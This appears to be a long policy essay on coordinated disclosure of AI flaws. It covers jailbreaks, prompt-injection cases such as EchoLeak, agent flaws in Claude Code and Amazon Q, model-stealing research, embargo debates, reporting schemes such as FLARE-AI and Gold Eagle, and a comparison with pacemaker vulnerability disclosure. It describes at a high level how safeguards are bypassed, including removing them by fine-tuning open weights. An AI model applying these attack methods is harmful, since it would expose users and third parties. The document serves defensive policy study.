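A similar case involved Amazon Q Developer, another coding assistant. The security firm Wiz reported a flaw in the product on 20 April 2026, and Amazon patched it on 12 May, according to ThreatCluster's *Amazon Q Developer Vulnerability Enables Cloud Credential Theft*. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, announced the flaw on 23 June in *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026). The faulty component was part of four plugins, and users of all four needed to update, according to The Hacker News (2026). CISA again recorded no exploitation.

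Amazon had nine weeks between the private report and its public announcement. During that time, Amazon also warned US officials about a flaw in Fable 5, which led to its suspension within about a day. The two flaws were very different, but the comparison shows how much time a vendor gains when everyone accepts the same procedure.

Vendors do not always take the last step of disclosing a flaw publicly. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that all three companies paid people who found flaws in AI agents but issued no CVE numbers or advisories for those flaws. People using older versions might never learn that they were exposed, because the scanners that companies use to find outdated software rely on CVE numbers.

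### The model-stealing disclosure of 2024

Coordinated disclosure had already worked for a flaw in a model itself. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed that an outsider could recover a secret part of a commercial model by sending it ordinary queries. They extracted the final layer of two older OpenAI models for under $20. They saw no immediate practical consequences, but said nobody had previously taken such precise information from a deployed model.

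According to its blog post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the team warned every company it knew to be vulnerable in December 2023, along with several others in case a variation of the attack worked on their models. It allowed the standard 90-day disclosure period. Google changed its service after that period, OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, and the paper came out later that month.

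The researchers also got permission before testing OpenAI's models, confirmed their results with the company, and deleted the stolen data. At OpenAI's request, they left the size of its GPT-3.5 Turbo models out of the paper. Readers could still evaluate the research without those numbers, which makes this a much better balance than an NDA that covers every finding.

Google and OpenAI responded by restricting which settings customers could combine in a query. This made the attack considerably more expensive, but still possible. The partial fix was acceptable because the remaining danger was small, and the same reasoning could apply to many minor jailbreaks.

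Unlike most finders, many of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind and one worked at OpenAI, so they were unlikely to have trouble getting a reply.

### OpenAI's rules for reports it receives and sends

OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report about its products within three business days. It shares the report only with relevant partners and asks the finder not to publish while it works on a fix. Once it has a fix or an adequate safeguard, it agrees on a publication schedule with the finder and offers public credit.

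The policy has no deadline. OpenAI's original bounty rules also required finders to get the company's permission before publishing, but OpenAI aimed to give it within 90 days of the report, according to SiliconANGLE (2023).

OpenAI can fix reported flaws reasonably quickly. In June 2025 it received a report of a flaw resembling EchoLeak in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which can search a user's email. It fixed the flaw in early August and acknowledged in September that it was resolved. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives these dates and reports finding no evidence of a public campaign against users.

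OpenAI also finds flaws in other people's software, increasingly with AI. The September 2025 version of its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* requires a security engineer to review each flaw that an automated system finds before OpenAI reports it. OpenAI then contacts the vendor or maintainer privately and usually publishes only with their explicit consent.

It can publish without consent in several situations:

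- There is credible evidence that attackers are already using the flaw.
- The vendor is unreachable, has not acted diligently, or seems unlikely to act.
- Publication is essential to protect OpenAI, its users, other people or the public interest.
- The law requires it.

OpenAI may also report the flaw to CISA or a similar body without the vendor's consent. But it does "not commit to strict publication timelines", and it reserves the right to depart from the policy.

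When OpenAI introduced the first version of its disclosure policy in June 2025, it expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones that might take longer to fix. Its *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) presents the open-ended schedule as friendly to developers, and it probably is, particularly for volunteers who maintain free software. But without a fixed deadline that applies equally to all vendors, OpenAI decides whether each one has been diligent enough, and some of them may be its competitors.

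The exceptions are sensible, and OpenAI should extend them to participants in its biology bounty, whose NDA states none.

### Rediscovery and the argument over embargoes

CISA keeps embargoes short partly because someone else may find the flaw. Carlini and colleagues learned that another group had found the same flaw they had at about the same time. AI tools make such rediscovery more likely because many people can use similar models to search the same code.

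Maintainers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read, began to question embargoes in April 2026. On a security mailing list, Jeremy Stanley described a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using AI. He was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw found with AI, and to stop handling such flaws in secret. He also worried that AI companies might train their models on users' conversations, and that a model could then reveal an embargoed flaw to someone else.

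Others on the list had already seen duplicate reports. Clemens Lang reported that independent groups using AI were finding the same flaws during the embargo. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), a leading maintainer of the Linux kernel, said duplicates arrived within the few days it took to merge a fix. Jacob Bachmeyer concluded that people should consider any flaw found by AI "already publicly known".

The kernel project soon adopted much the same position. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote in May that AI reports had made its private security list "almost entirely unmanageable". Several researchers often report the same bug on the same day, according to the project's new documentation (Slashdot, *Linus Torvalds*). Under that documentation, people should treat bugs found with AI as public and send them directly to the responsible maintainers, with a verified way to reproduce the problem, Tom's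 Hardware reported. Oracle engineer Coopersmith (2026) pointed to maintainers of widely used internet address software who seemed to agree.

In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Dahlman (2026) gave the most detailed defence of embargoes. He thought Stanley's worry about training data was misplaced, because the list allows embargoes of at most 14 days and training a major model takes much longer. He also distinguished flaws that a small model finds on a home computer from those that take tens of thousands of dollars of computing to find, which few people are likely to stumble on.

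Dahlman mainly argued that AI speeds up finding flaws more than fixing them. Ending an embargo turns every report into an emergency and makes maintainers lose time switching between tasks, without producing a fix any sooner. Walton (2026) was more hopeful about repairs and repeated Anthropic's suggestion that AI could also remove duplicates, assess reports and draft fixes. But he warned that projects would need thorough tests, since people might not check AI's work closely.

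A simple calculation shows why both sides have a point. If other people independently find a flaw once every 30 days on average, the chance that nobody else finds it during an embargo of T days is e^(−T/30). That chance is about 63% for 14 days but only 5% for 90 days, so someone else will almost certainly find the flaw during a long embargo.

Most people who send duplicate reports to maintainers are trying to help. If only one in ten people who rediscovered the flaw were attackers, the chance of an attacker finding it within 90 days would be about 26%. Publishing the flaw immediately would reveal it to every attacker at once. An imperfect embargo can therefore be worthwhile when a fix takes months, as it did for the pacemakers, but if a fix takes three days, the embargo protects users only that long and may not be worth the administrative work.

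These rates are only illustrative, because duplicate reports don't show how many attackers have found a flaw and kept it secret. According to Slashdot, the kernel documentation also says that most bugs reported to the security team are ordinary bugs that reporters wrongly labelled as security flaws. The large number of reports is therefore a better reason to filter them than to abandon embargoes everywhere.

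The debate weakens the case for long or open-ended deadlines. EchoLeak took specialists three months to find in early 2025, and it stayed undisclosed through a five-month embargo. With the tools available in late 2026, a vendor would take a much bigger risk by assuming that nobody else would find such a flaw for five months.

### Why these flaws were easier to handle

The vendors could reproduce the faults. Anthropic, for example, could open a test project and see whether Claude Code ran a command before the user approved it. Unlike in the Fable 5 dispute, it did not have to decide how dangerous an answer was or whether a weaker model could have given the same one.

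It was also clear which company was responsible for each flaw. Microsoft ran Copilot, and Anthropic wrote Claude Code. Model stealing affected several companies, but it worked only against those that offered a particular setting, so the researchers could work out whom to warn. By contrast, someone who finds a universal jailbreak may have to test every major model to learn which ones it affects.

Finally, the vendors could test their fixes. Anthropic could check directly whether Claude Code still contacted an outside server before the user agreed to trust a project, whereas no test can cover every rewording of a jailbreak. TechTarget reported that OpenAI gave a similar reason in 2023 for leaving model safety issues out of its bug bounty, saying they were not "individual, discrete bugs". Prompt injection falls somewhere in between. Microsoft could stop the EchoLeak attack, but Gruss did not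 think AI agents in general could yet reliably separate instructions from data.

A vendor can dispute responsibility even for a clear-cut fault. In December 2025, the security firm Mindgard reported that Cursor, an AI code editor, could run an attacker's code when a user opened a project. Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* says Cursor responded publicly only after the firm published details of the unfixed flaw more than six months later, and then described the problem as partly the user's responsibility. If Mindgard's account is accurate, the firm waited about twice the usual 90 days and still had to publish before a fix existed.

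## Proposals for a shared body to receive AI flaw reports

Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models has to warn each company separately. If the finder has joined OpenAI's or Anthropic's weapons bounty, the NDA may forbid this. A finder who has not signed an NDA may want to contact a dozen organisations, and filling in their forms could take a day or more, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

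Since 2025, researchers, companies and governments have proposed or set up several ways to share reports of AI flaws. None of them includes the power to order a company to fix a jailbreak.

| Scheme | Legal standing | Who takes part | Evidence of use by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure Coordination Center | Proposal | Nobody yet | Led to FLARE-AI |
| FLARE-AI | Voluntary | Anyone may report, and a few organisations accept delivery | Working demo |
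| Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse | Proposal | Nobody yet | None |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Voluntary agreement | Six AI companies | Members have shared jailbreaks, but no figures are public |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre's suggestions | Advice | Any company that follows them | Unclear |
| Gold Eagle, the US clearinghouse | Executive order, voluntary for companies | Federal agencies, software groups and infrastructure operators | Reporting tool launched in August |
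| CNAS's process for jailbreaks | Proposal | Nobody yet | None known |

### The March 2025 proposal

Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors set out the most detailed early plan in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They wanted people who find flaws to file a standard report, AI companies to run proper disclosure programmes, and a new Disclosure Coordination Center to pass each report to everyone affected. Some of the co-authors worked at Google and Microsoft, but their involvement didn't commit either company to the plan.

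The standard report form resembles those used for software flaws. In an invented example, a cooking assistant often gives pancake recipes in cups and ounces, although its maker promises metric measurements. The table fills in the form's main parts, as Longpre and Appel describe them, for this flaw.

| Part of the report | Example entry |
|---|---|
| System | Cooking assistant, version 2.1, on the maker's website |
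| Time | 3 March 2026, 14:10 |
| Description | Gives pancake recipes in cups and ounces |
| How to reproduce it | Ask for a pancake recipe in a new conversation |
| Policy violated | The maker's promise to use metric units |
| How often it happens | 34 of 100 requests for pancakes, 1 of 100 for other dishes |
| Tags | Low severity, may affect other products |

The time matters because a company can change a model on its own servers without telling users, which may make the flaw impossible to reproduce. The company also needs to know how the finder accessed the model. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that the same model may be available on a website, through an API, and inside another company's product. Most existing forms ask only for the model's name.

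The frequency matters because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If a jailbreak works on 5% of attempts, an engineer who tries it 20 times has about a 36% chance of never seeing it work, and might close the report as false. If the finder states the success rate, the engineer can work out how many attempts to make when reproducing the jailbreak and when testing the fix.

Longpre and Appel want companies' disclosure programmes to offer researchers a safe harbor unless there is evidence that the researchers broke the testing rules. Without one, broad terms of service can deter researchers, for instance by banning "automatic data collection". Longpre and Appel also want people who find flaws to be able to report them anonymously and stay in touch while the company works on a fix, which an ordinary email address doesn't support well.

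The Disclosure Coordination Center would handle flaws that transfer between systems. In the pancake example, the fault might come from a model that the cooking company licensed. A supermarket's recipe app could have the same fault, and the finder would not be able to tell. The center would send the report to the model's developer, the companies that host or build on the model and, where appropriate, government agencies. It would tell the public after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the center would set the length of the delay and consider requests for more time.

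### FLARE-AI

Several of the same researchers released FLARE-AI, a free website for reporting AI flaws, on 1 July 2026. They first consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and surveyed 12 existing reporting systems, which varied widely. OpenAI's bug bounty form had 7 fields, while a form run by MITRE, a US research non-profit, had 53. Only 3 of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports.

FLARE-AI requires only six fields because finders want short forms, but it offers up to 30 because recipients want detail. It shows only the fields that apply. The first two questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intentions could use it. The pancake fault would count as a hazard because the answer to both is no. A jailbreak that nobody had yet misused would count as a vulnerability because it has caused no harm but could be used maliciously. A third question identifies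 reports involving child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal to possess even as evidence. FLARE-AI does not accept these reports and directs the finder to the proper authorities.

The finder can then download the finished report or choose recipients from a list of developers, government agencies and databases. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that reports sent to CERT/CC, one of the options, enter VINCE, the platform CERT/CC already uses for software flaws. CERT/CC staff and a specialist AI team review each report and, if they think it warrants action, contact the affected companies. They can also issue a CVE number and publish a notice, much as Homeland Security did for the pacemakers in 2017.

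Using CERT/CC would avoid having to build a new institution and persuade companies to trust it. But CERT/CC's methods suit flaws with a clear owner and a testable fix, and jailbreaks often have neither. Its reviewers would also have to decide which jailbreaks should get a CVE number.

There is little evidence yet that FLARE-AI works in practice. At launch it could deliver reports to only a few organisations. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design, but this does not commit their companies to act on reports. Longpre and colleagues tested early versions with security researchers, who filed reports about real flaws they had found. The tests did not measure whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs, which Longpre and colleagues left to future research. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who support FLARE-AI, say it depends on AI companies choosing to engage.

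If the system succeeds, many near-identical reports could flood it. Security researchers raised this risk with the team, and it has already happened to the maintainers of the Linux kernel. The website could also send a worthless report to a dozen recipients at once, so CERT/CC's review may prove more valuable than the automatic delivery.

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that gathering flaw reports in one place would attract attackers. To reduce this risk, FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally, and a finder can create a report without leaving a copy on its servers. This protects the website better than the reports, because every recipient still keeps a copy. Planned tools would also let recipients retrieve past reports and export them in bulk, which would require someone to store them.

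### A clearinghouse that grades and pays

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to do much more than forward reports. It would have four functions:

1. **Take in reports** all year from users and outside researchers, after checking who they are.
2. **Grade them** by a common standard written with the AI companies, with outside specialists checking whether a model's answers are really dangerous.
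3. **Coordinate the fix** by telling every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo, and by helping companies share their solutions.
4. **Reward and publish** by paying finders from a fund supplied by the companies, helping them publish with credit, and releasing statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took.

Independent grading would remove the conflict of interest a company has when it uses its own severity scale, as Anthropic does with CJS. The statistics could also help customers and regulators compare how quickly companies fix jailbreaks, which they currently have no good way to do. But the companies would still pay for the bounties, so the clearinghouse would need a fund that no single company could cut off after a bad grade.

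The identity checks conflict with Longpre and Appel's support for anonymous reports. They make sense for paying bounties or giving someone access to other people's jailbreaks, but less sense for receiving a warning, which is just as useful if the sender is anonymous. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre suggested a mixed model for companies' own programmes, with open reporting and extra access for trusted testers. This would allow both anonymous reports and identity checks. A company's own programme wouldn't pass reports to other companies, but a clearinghouse could adopt the same model.

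Grading also makes the risk of theft harder to avoid. FLARE-AI can forward a report without keeping it, but a grader needs the working jailbreak and some of the harmful answers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest that the clearinghouse could host shared datasets for training classifiers. Each company already holds such material about its own models, but a thief who broke into the clearinghouse might get unfixed jailbreaks for every major model.

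The clearinghouse could limit the damage by deleting dangerous answers once specialists had graded them. It could keep the jailbreaks until the companies had tested their fixes. Even so, such a body should probably start by forwarding reports and take on grading only when it can protect what it stores.

The embargo's length is harder to set when several companies must fix the flaw. Suppose six companies receive the same jailbreak and each has an 80% chance of fixing it within 30 days. If those chances are independent, there is only about a 26% chance that all six will finish in time. A clearinghouse that waits for the slowest company lets that company decide when the embargo ends, but publishing on schedule exposes that company's users. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call for "reasonable time" without specifying a number of days. Longpre and Appel would let their center decide case by case.

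A fixed deadline would be easier to defend if the clearinghouse published only that the jailbreak existed and how long each company took to fix it. This would pressure slow companies and give attackers little help. The clearinghouse could keep the method secret for longer, perhaps permanently if it also worked on a model that people can download, because the developer can't fix copies on other people's computers.

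A clearinghouse would also create a dated record of when each company learned about a jailbreak, which could deter companies that fear negligence claims from joining. But the clearinghouse could still send warnings to companies that stay out, and ignoring those warnings could also hurt them in court. Barton-Cooper and Gleave expect legal and regulatory pressure to push companies towards taking part. That seems more likely if lawmakers protect companies from liability for sharing a report but not for failing to act on it.

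### What AI companies share with each other

The big AI companies already have a private way to warn one another. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about jailbreaks and other flaws, attempts to break into or manipulate their models, and dangerous capabilities. Before the agreement, the Forum had informally helped notify researchers at other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

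By May 2026, six companies were sharing information under the agreement: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may use what they receive only for safety and security purposes. For example, a company may use a jailbreak it receives from a rival to test its own safeguards, but not in its advertising. The Forum also set up legal arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law, since regulators can be suspicious when competitors exchange information.

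In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) said the details of how the agreement was implemented and used were unclear. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, published in February 2026, reports that members had shared collections of jailbreaks under the agreement. In May, the Forum added that the exchanges had led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but it gave no figures or examples of jailbreaks that one company fixed because another had warned it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to publish how much they use the agreement, which they could do without revealing any jailbreaks.

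The agreement could solve much of the problem without a new institution. A bounty NDA restricts the finder, so the company that receives a jailbreak can presumably still pass it on to the other members. But this relies on the company's goodwill. An outside finder can't submit a report to the Forum or check whether a company forwarded it, and a company may not want its rivals to know how someone broke its safeguards. SpaceXAI, which Barton-Cooper says never properly answered his report, was not one of the six. The Forum planned a trial with other leading AI companies.

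The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) also warns that companies will share less if doing so could lead to lawsuits, penalties or a competitive disadvantage. It argues that voluntary sharing should not automatically trigger a duty to report to the government. That would probably make companies more open with each other, but it would also suit companies that wanted to hide their failures from regulators. A sensible rule could protect early warnings and still require a report once a jailbreak had caused serious harm.

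### The US government's clearinghouse

On 2 June 2026, a week before Anthropic launched Fable 5, President Trump ordered the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), requires the Treasury to work with CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Cyber Director. The clearinghouse is meant to prevent duplicated searches for software flaws, confirm the flaws people find, and decide which to fix first. Companies take part voluntarily, and the order gives nobody a right to sue the government if the clearinghouse mishandles a report.

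Section 2(d), which creates the clearinghouse, covers "software vulnerabilities" and does not mention jailbreaks. A flaw in an AI coding assistant, or a flaw that an AI model found in other software, would fit. A prompt that makes a chatbot explain how to build a weapon would not obviously fit, because the software may be working as designed.

The White House launched the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. The initiative included unnamed open-source software groups and critical infrastructure operators. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration had not said which agency would run Gold Eagle day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. In August, CISA and the Treasury released a reporting tool meant to spot duplicates and help confirm flaws (Jamison,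 *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, 2026).

In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reports that experts thought the government had promised too much, though they said Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to repair first. There is little public evidence of how much anyone has used it since.

The unanswered question about data protection matters because the Treasury is already a target. In November 2026, its financial crimes bureau, FinCEN, took systems offline after an intruder gained access to some of them. *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident* (Greig, 2026) adds that Chinese state-backed groups were accused of breaching the department in 2024 and 2025. The article does not connect the latest breach to Gold Eagle, but these incidents weaken the case for storing details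 of unfixed flaws in the same department without explaining the safeguards.

CNAS proposed a separate government process for jailbreaks on 26 June, two weeks after the suspension of Fable 5. CAISI and the NSA would receive each report, reproduce the jailbreak and variations of it, and test them on models from different companies. They would then judge the danger, inform other agencies and authorise publication. The two agencies would also meet AI companies every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders had the advantage.

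Testing across companies would show which models have the flaw, which a single finder often can't determine. Government testers also have the expertise and, for weapons, the security clearances to judge dangerous answers. But letting officials authorise publication would give them the same power over finders that companies now have through NDAs, unless the process included a deadline. Some finders would also distrust the NSA, which helps fix security flaws but also exploits them to spy on foreign targets.

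AI companies have their own reason to be wary of volunteering jailbreaks to a government body. Section 3 of the June order invited them to show the government new models before release and said that nothing in that section authorised mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used separate export powers against Fable 5 over one jailbreak.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse would face the same difficulty, since it would notify the government and the companies at the same time. Notifying the government early is justified when a jailbreak could help someone carry out a mass attack. For less serious jailbreaks, the clearinghouse could give the companies a few days to respond before it told officials. It could publish the rule in advance so that companies would know when the government would be told.

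## Where the pacemaker precedent fits AI models and where it fails

Published work on AI flaws mentions medical devices only in passing. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposed extending coordinated disclosure to any unexpected model behaviour outside the model's intended scope. It notes that the FDA had already built coordinated disclosure into its guidance for device makers, as does the FLARE-AI paper by Longpre and colleagues. Neither paper compares the St. Jude case with a jailbreak, so the table does this using the facts of the cases.

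| Point of comparison | St. Jude's heart devices | Jailbreaks of AI models | Does the precedent fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's reasons to deny a flaw | Sales and a pending takeover | Sales and a reputation for safety | Yes |
| Checking a claim | Requires details that a careful finder withholds | The same, but the vendor may have usage records | Mostly |
| Who pays the testers | A short seller and its lawyers | Often the vendor | Yes |
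| Cost of a fix to users | Clinic visits and rare malfunctions | Blocked harmless requests and less privacy | Yes |
| What a fix does | Closes a defined fault | Lowers a success rate | Partly |
| Who gets the fix | Patients who come to a clinic | Everyone if the vendor hosts the model, but not every copy of published weights | No |
| Who bears the harm | The patient, who also chooses whether to update | Mostly third parties, who have no choice | No |
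| Other vendors | Mostly one company's problem | Often several companies' problem | Partly |
| Severity | Depends on what the flaw does to the device | Depends on what other tools can already do | Partly |
| Regulator's powers | Established recall powers | No equivalent US law, but EU powers exist | Not in the US |

### What carries over

St. Jude and the AI companies have similar reasons to play down a reported flaw, but they tend to dispute different things. St. Jude called MedSec's claims untrue, while Anthropic argued that Amazon's finding was minor. Anthropic could hardly deny that a narrow jailbreak was possible, because it had said at Fable 5's launch that someone would probably find a universal one eventually.

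Even well-connected testers such as Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, often face such disputes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that companies listen to FAR.AI's findings but contest their severity, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act. Bishop Fox could show that St. Jude's devices had a flaw by sending a command to an implant, but someone who reports a jailbreak has no test that simple to show that it is serious.

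A company can also avoid having to deny flaws by not looking for them. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) warns that without settled disclosure norms, organisations may prefer not to learn about flaws in their AI systems and may spend too little on finding them. St. Jude did commission an outside assessment in 2014, but then understated the risks that the assessment found.

Outsiders still can't check a claim when the finder withholds the details, but the vendor of a hosted AI model has more evidence than St. Jude had. MedSec ran its tests on its own equipment, so St. Jude could say it hadn't seen the proof. Fable 5 runs on servers that record how people use it, and Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days, partly to research jailbreaks. Anthropic could therefore compare Pliny's screenshots with its own records.

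Bishop Fox worked for the short seller's lawyers, which was a reason to treat its findings with some caution. In AI, the vendor more often pays for the evaluation, and this arrangement is about to become more common. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The deadline is part of a White House accord that Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, calls nonbinding. Listed companies also pay the accountants who audit them, but those accountants have legal duties and a regulator that can punish them, neither of which a nonbinding accord can create.

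Fixes have drawbacks for users in both fields. Pacemaker patients accepted a small risk of malfunction, while Fable 5's safety margin blocks some of its users' harmless requests. Those users also give up some privacy under the 30-day retention rule, which Anthropic says "carries real costs" in its relations with customers. Abbott's patients had better information about the tradeoff because Abbott published failure rates, while Anthropic has published no equivalent for its new classifier.

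### A patch and a lower success rate

People use "fix" to mean several things. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* distinguishes patching, which removes a flaw, from mitigation, which makes exploitation rarer or less harmful but leaves the flaw in place. Remediation includes patching but also more drastic steps, such as taking a system out of service. By these definitions, the pacemaker firmware was close to a patch and Anthropic's new classifier was a mitigation. Suspending Fable 5 for 19 days was temporary remediation.

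The difference matters most when an attacker can keep trying. Anthropic says its classifier stops Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. If 1% of attempts succeeded and each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A pacemaker that checks authorisation correctly will reject forged commands no matter how many an attacker sends.

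Real attempts aren't independent, because a prompt that fails once may keep failing. The calculation still shows why vendors combine classifiers with monitoring. If the vendor notices the attacker and closes the account after ten attempts, the chance of at least one success falls to about 10%.

The difference between a pacemaker patch and a jailbreak fix is partly a matter of degree. CISA said Abbott's firmware would "help mitigate" the pacemaker flaws, and the update worked partly by limiting the commands that anyone could send by radio. An outside security firm verified the result, but CISA did not promise that the pacemakers could no longer be attacked. Some jailbreak fixes also work better than others. If Barton-Cooper and Gleave are right that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks, a good fix may come fairly close to a patch for that class.

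Pacemaker fixes and jailbreak fixes need different announcements. Abbott could name the firmware version that contained the repair, and a doctor could check whether a patient's pacemaker had it. When a company says it has "fixed" a jailbreak, readers learn little unless it also reports how often the jailbreak still works and which variations it tested.

### Hosted models and published weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has a copy can run the model without its developer. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private and sells access, so it can change the safeguards for every customer at once. Other developers let anyone download their weights, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that nobody can then withdraw every copy. The developer can release a safer version but can't make people use it, and products that other companies build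 on the original have the same flaws.

Pacemakers fall somewhere in between. Abbott couldn't update them remotely, and most patients left their next clinic visit with the old firmware. But patients had a reason to update, because the flaw put their own safety at risk. Someone who deliberately keeps a less safe copy of a model may be the attacker. Even if 99% of users switch to the safer version, the public isn't protected from the rest.

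An attacker who has a model's weights may not need a jailbreak, because people can remove the model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on selected examples. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that fine-tuning the largest models takes resources and expertise, so fewer people can do it. But one person who succeeds can share the altered model with many others. Nobody can centrally monitor what they do with it, a problem that *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) discusses.

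An embargo therefore does little to protect people from misuse of a model whose weights are already public. It can still be worthwhile if the same jailbreak works on hosted models, since their vendors can use the time to respond.

Developers can make published models safer before release. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tests removing material related to biological threats from the training data. It quotes earlier research finding that fine-tuning usually puts a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities, so later training can quickly restore the hidden abilities. If the model never learned the material, later training has much less to restore.

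The team trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the filtered data. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about biological threats. The filtering did not noticeably harm the models' unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool.

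Filtering training data is the best answer so far to the claim that nobody can protect published weights. It is more like designing a secure implant than recalling a faulty one, so it can't address a danger that the developer discovers after release. It probably suits biology better than cybersecurity, because a model trained without information about software flaws can't help repair them.

Central control of a hosted model also has drawbacks. A pacemaker patient could decline the update, but a security team that relied on Fable 5 couldn't keep the old classifier. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open ones, so an ability that a government removes by suspending a hosted model may soon reappear in an open model, which nobody can suspend.

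### Who bears the harm

Pacemaker patients faced the danger of an attack themselves and decided, with a doctor's advice, whether to accept the risks of the update. Someone who jailbreaks a model usually wants the answer it gives, and other people suffer the consequences. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and attacks. They also say Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks.

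A jailbreak of an AI model may harm people who have never used the model. Anthropic includes the sabotage of medical devices among the uses that Fable 5's classifiers should always block. A successful jailbreak could endanger a pacemaker patient who has never heard of Fable 5.

This makes the FDA's approach of leaving the decision to patients and doctors a poor model for jailbreaks. One patient's refusal to update put nobody else at risk. When an AI company loosens a classifier, its customers benefit but strangers take on the extra risk, and tightening it has the opposite effects. Customers can complain or move to a competitor, so a company will hear more from them than from the people its safeguards protect.

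The argument that the public has a right to know about each flaw is weaker for AI models than for pacemakers. Patients who heard about the pacemaker flaws could at least discuss them with a doctor. A member of the public who hears about a chatbot jailbreak can do almost nothing about it, and benefits only if the publicity makes the vendor or a government act.

The pacemaker precedent fits prompt injection much better than it fits jailbreaks. The EchoLeak flaw could have exposed the data of Copilot users who had not tried to misuse the product. Customers in that position need to know about the danger and may be able to reduce it, for example by limiting what an AI agent can read.

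Letting victims sue is one way to make companies consider outsiders. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the SAFE AI Act, a draft US bill, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That would clearly help a victim whose computer was broken into by an AI agent acting by itself. It's less clear that the bill would help the victim of a criminal who jailbroke a model and then carried out the attack, since the criminal intended the harm.

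### Weaknesses that several vendors share

MedSec's findings were mainly one company's problem, because St. Jude controlled the firmware in its implants, whereas jailbreaks often transfer between vendors.

Medical devices can share weaknesses too. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) cites a study that found 993 flaws in the hardware, operating systems and applications of 966 medical products from 117 vendors. Of these flaws, 160 had publicly available exploits. A flaw in a widely used operating system can affect devices from many manufacturers, so the difference between the two fields is smaller than the St. Jude case suggests.

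A device maker can usually check a list of components to find out whether its product contains a faulty one, and US law now requires such a list for new connected devices. An AI company can't look up whether its model has a particular weakness, because the cause may be a training method that many developers use in slightly different ways.

Longpre and colleagues point to existing work on multi-vendor disclosure, such as the Vultron protocol, which formally tracks each party's progress. Such a protocol could record which companies had received a jailbreak, confirmed it and fixed it. The finder or a coordinator would still have to work out which companies to include.

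### Severity that changes with other tools

A jailbreak's CJS grade can fall as other tools improve, whereas a pacemaker flaw's CVSS base score doesn't change when attackers learn to break into other devices. A severe jailbreak's grade could therefore fall in the months after a finder reports it, even if the vendor does nothing, and a vendor that expects this has some reason to delay.

In the pacemaker case, CISA also recorded that someone had publicly demonstrated the attacks, that exploit code wasn't public, and that an attack would take a high level of skill. Any of these facts could have changed while the flaw stayed the same. CISA reported them separately from the base score, so readers could see both what the flaw could do and how hard it was to exploit at the time.

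A jailbreak report could make the same distinction by describing what the jailbreak unblocks and then stating, with a date, which other tools offer the same help. This would keep the useful part of Anthropic's approach without making a dangerous ability look harmless just because several products have it.

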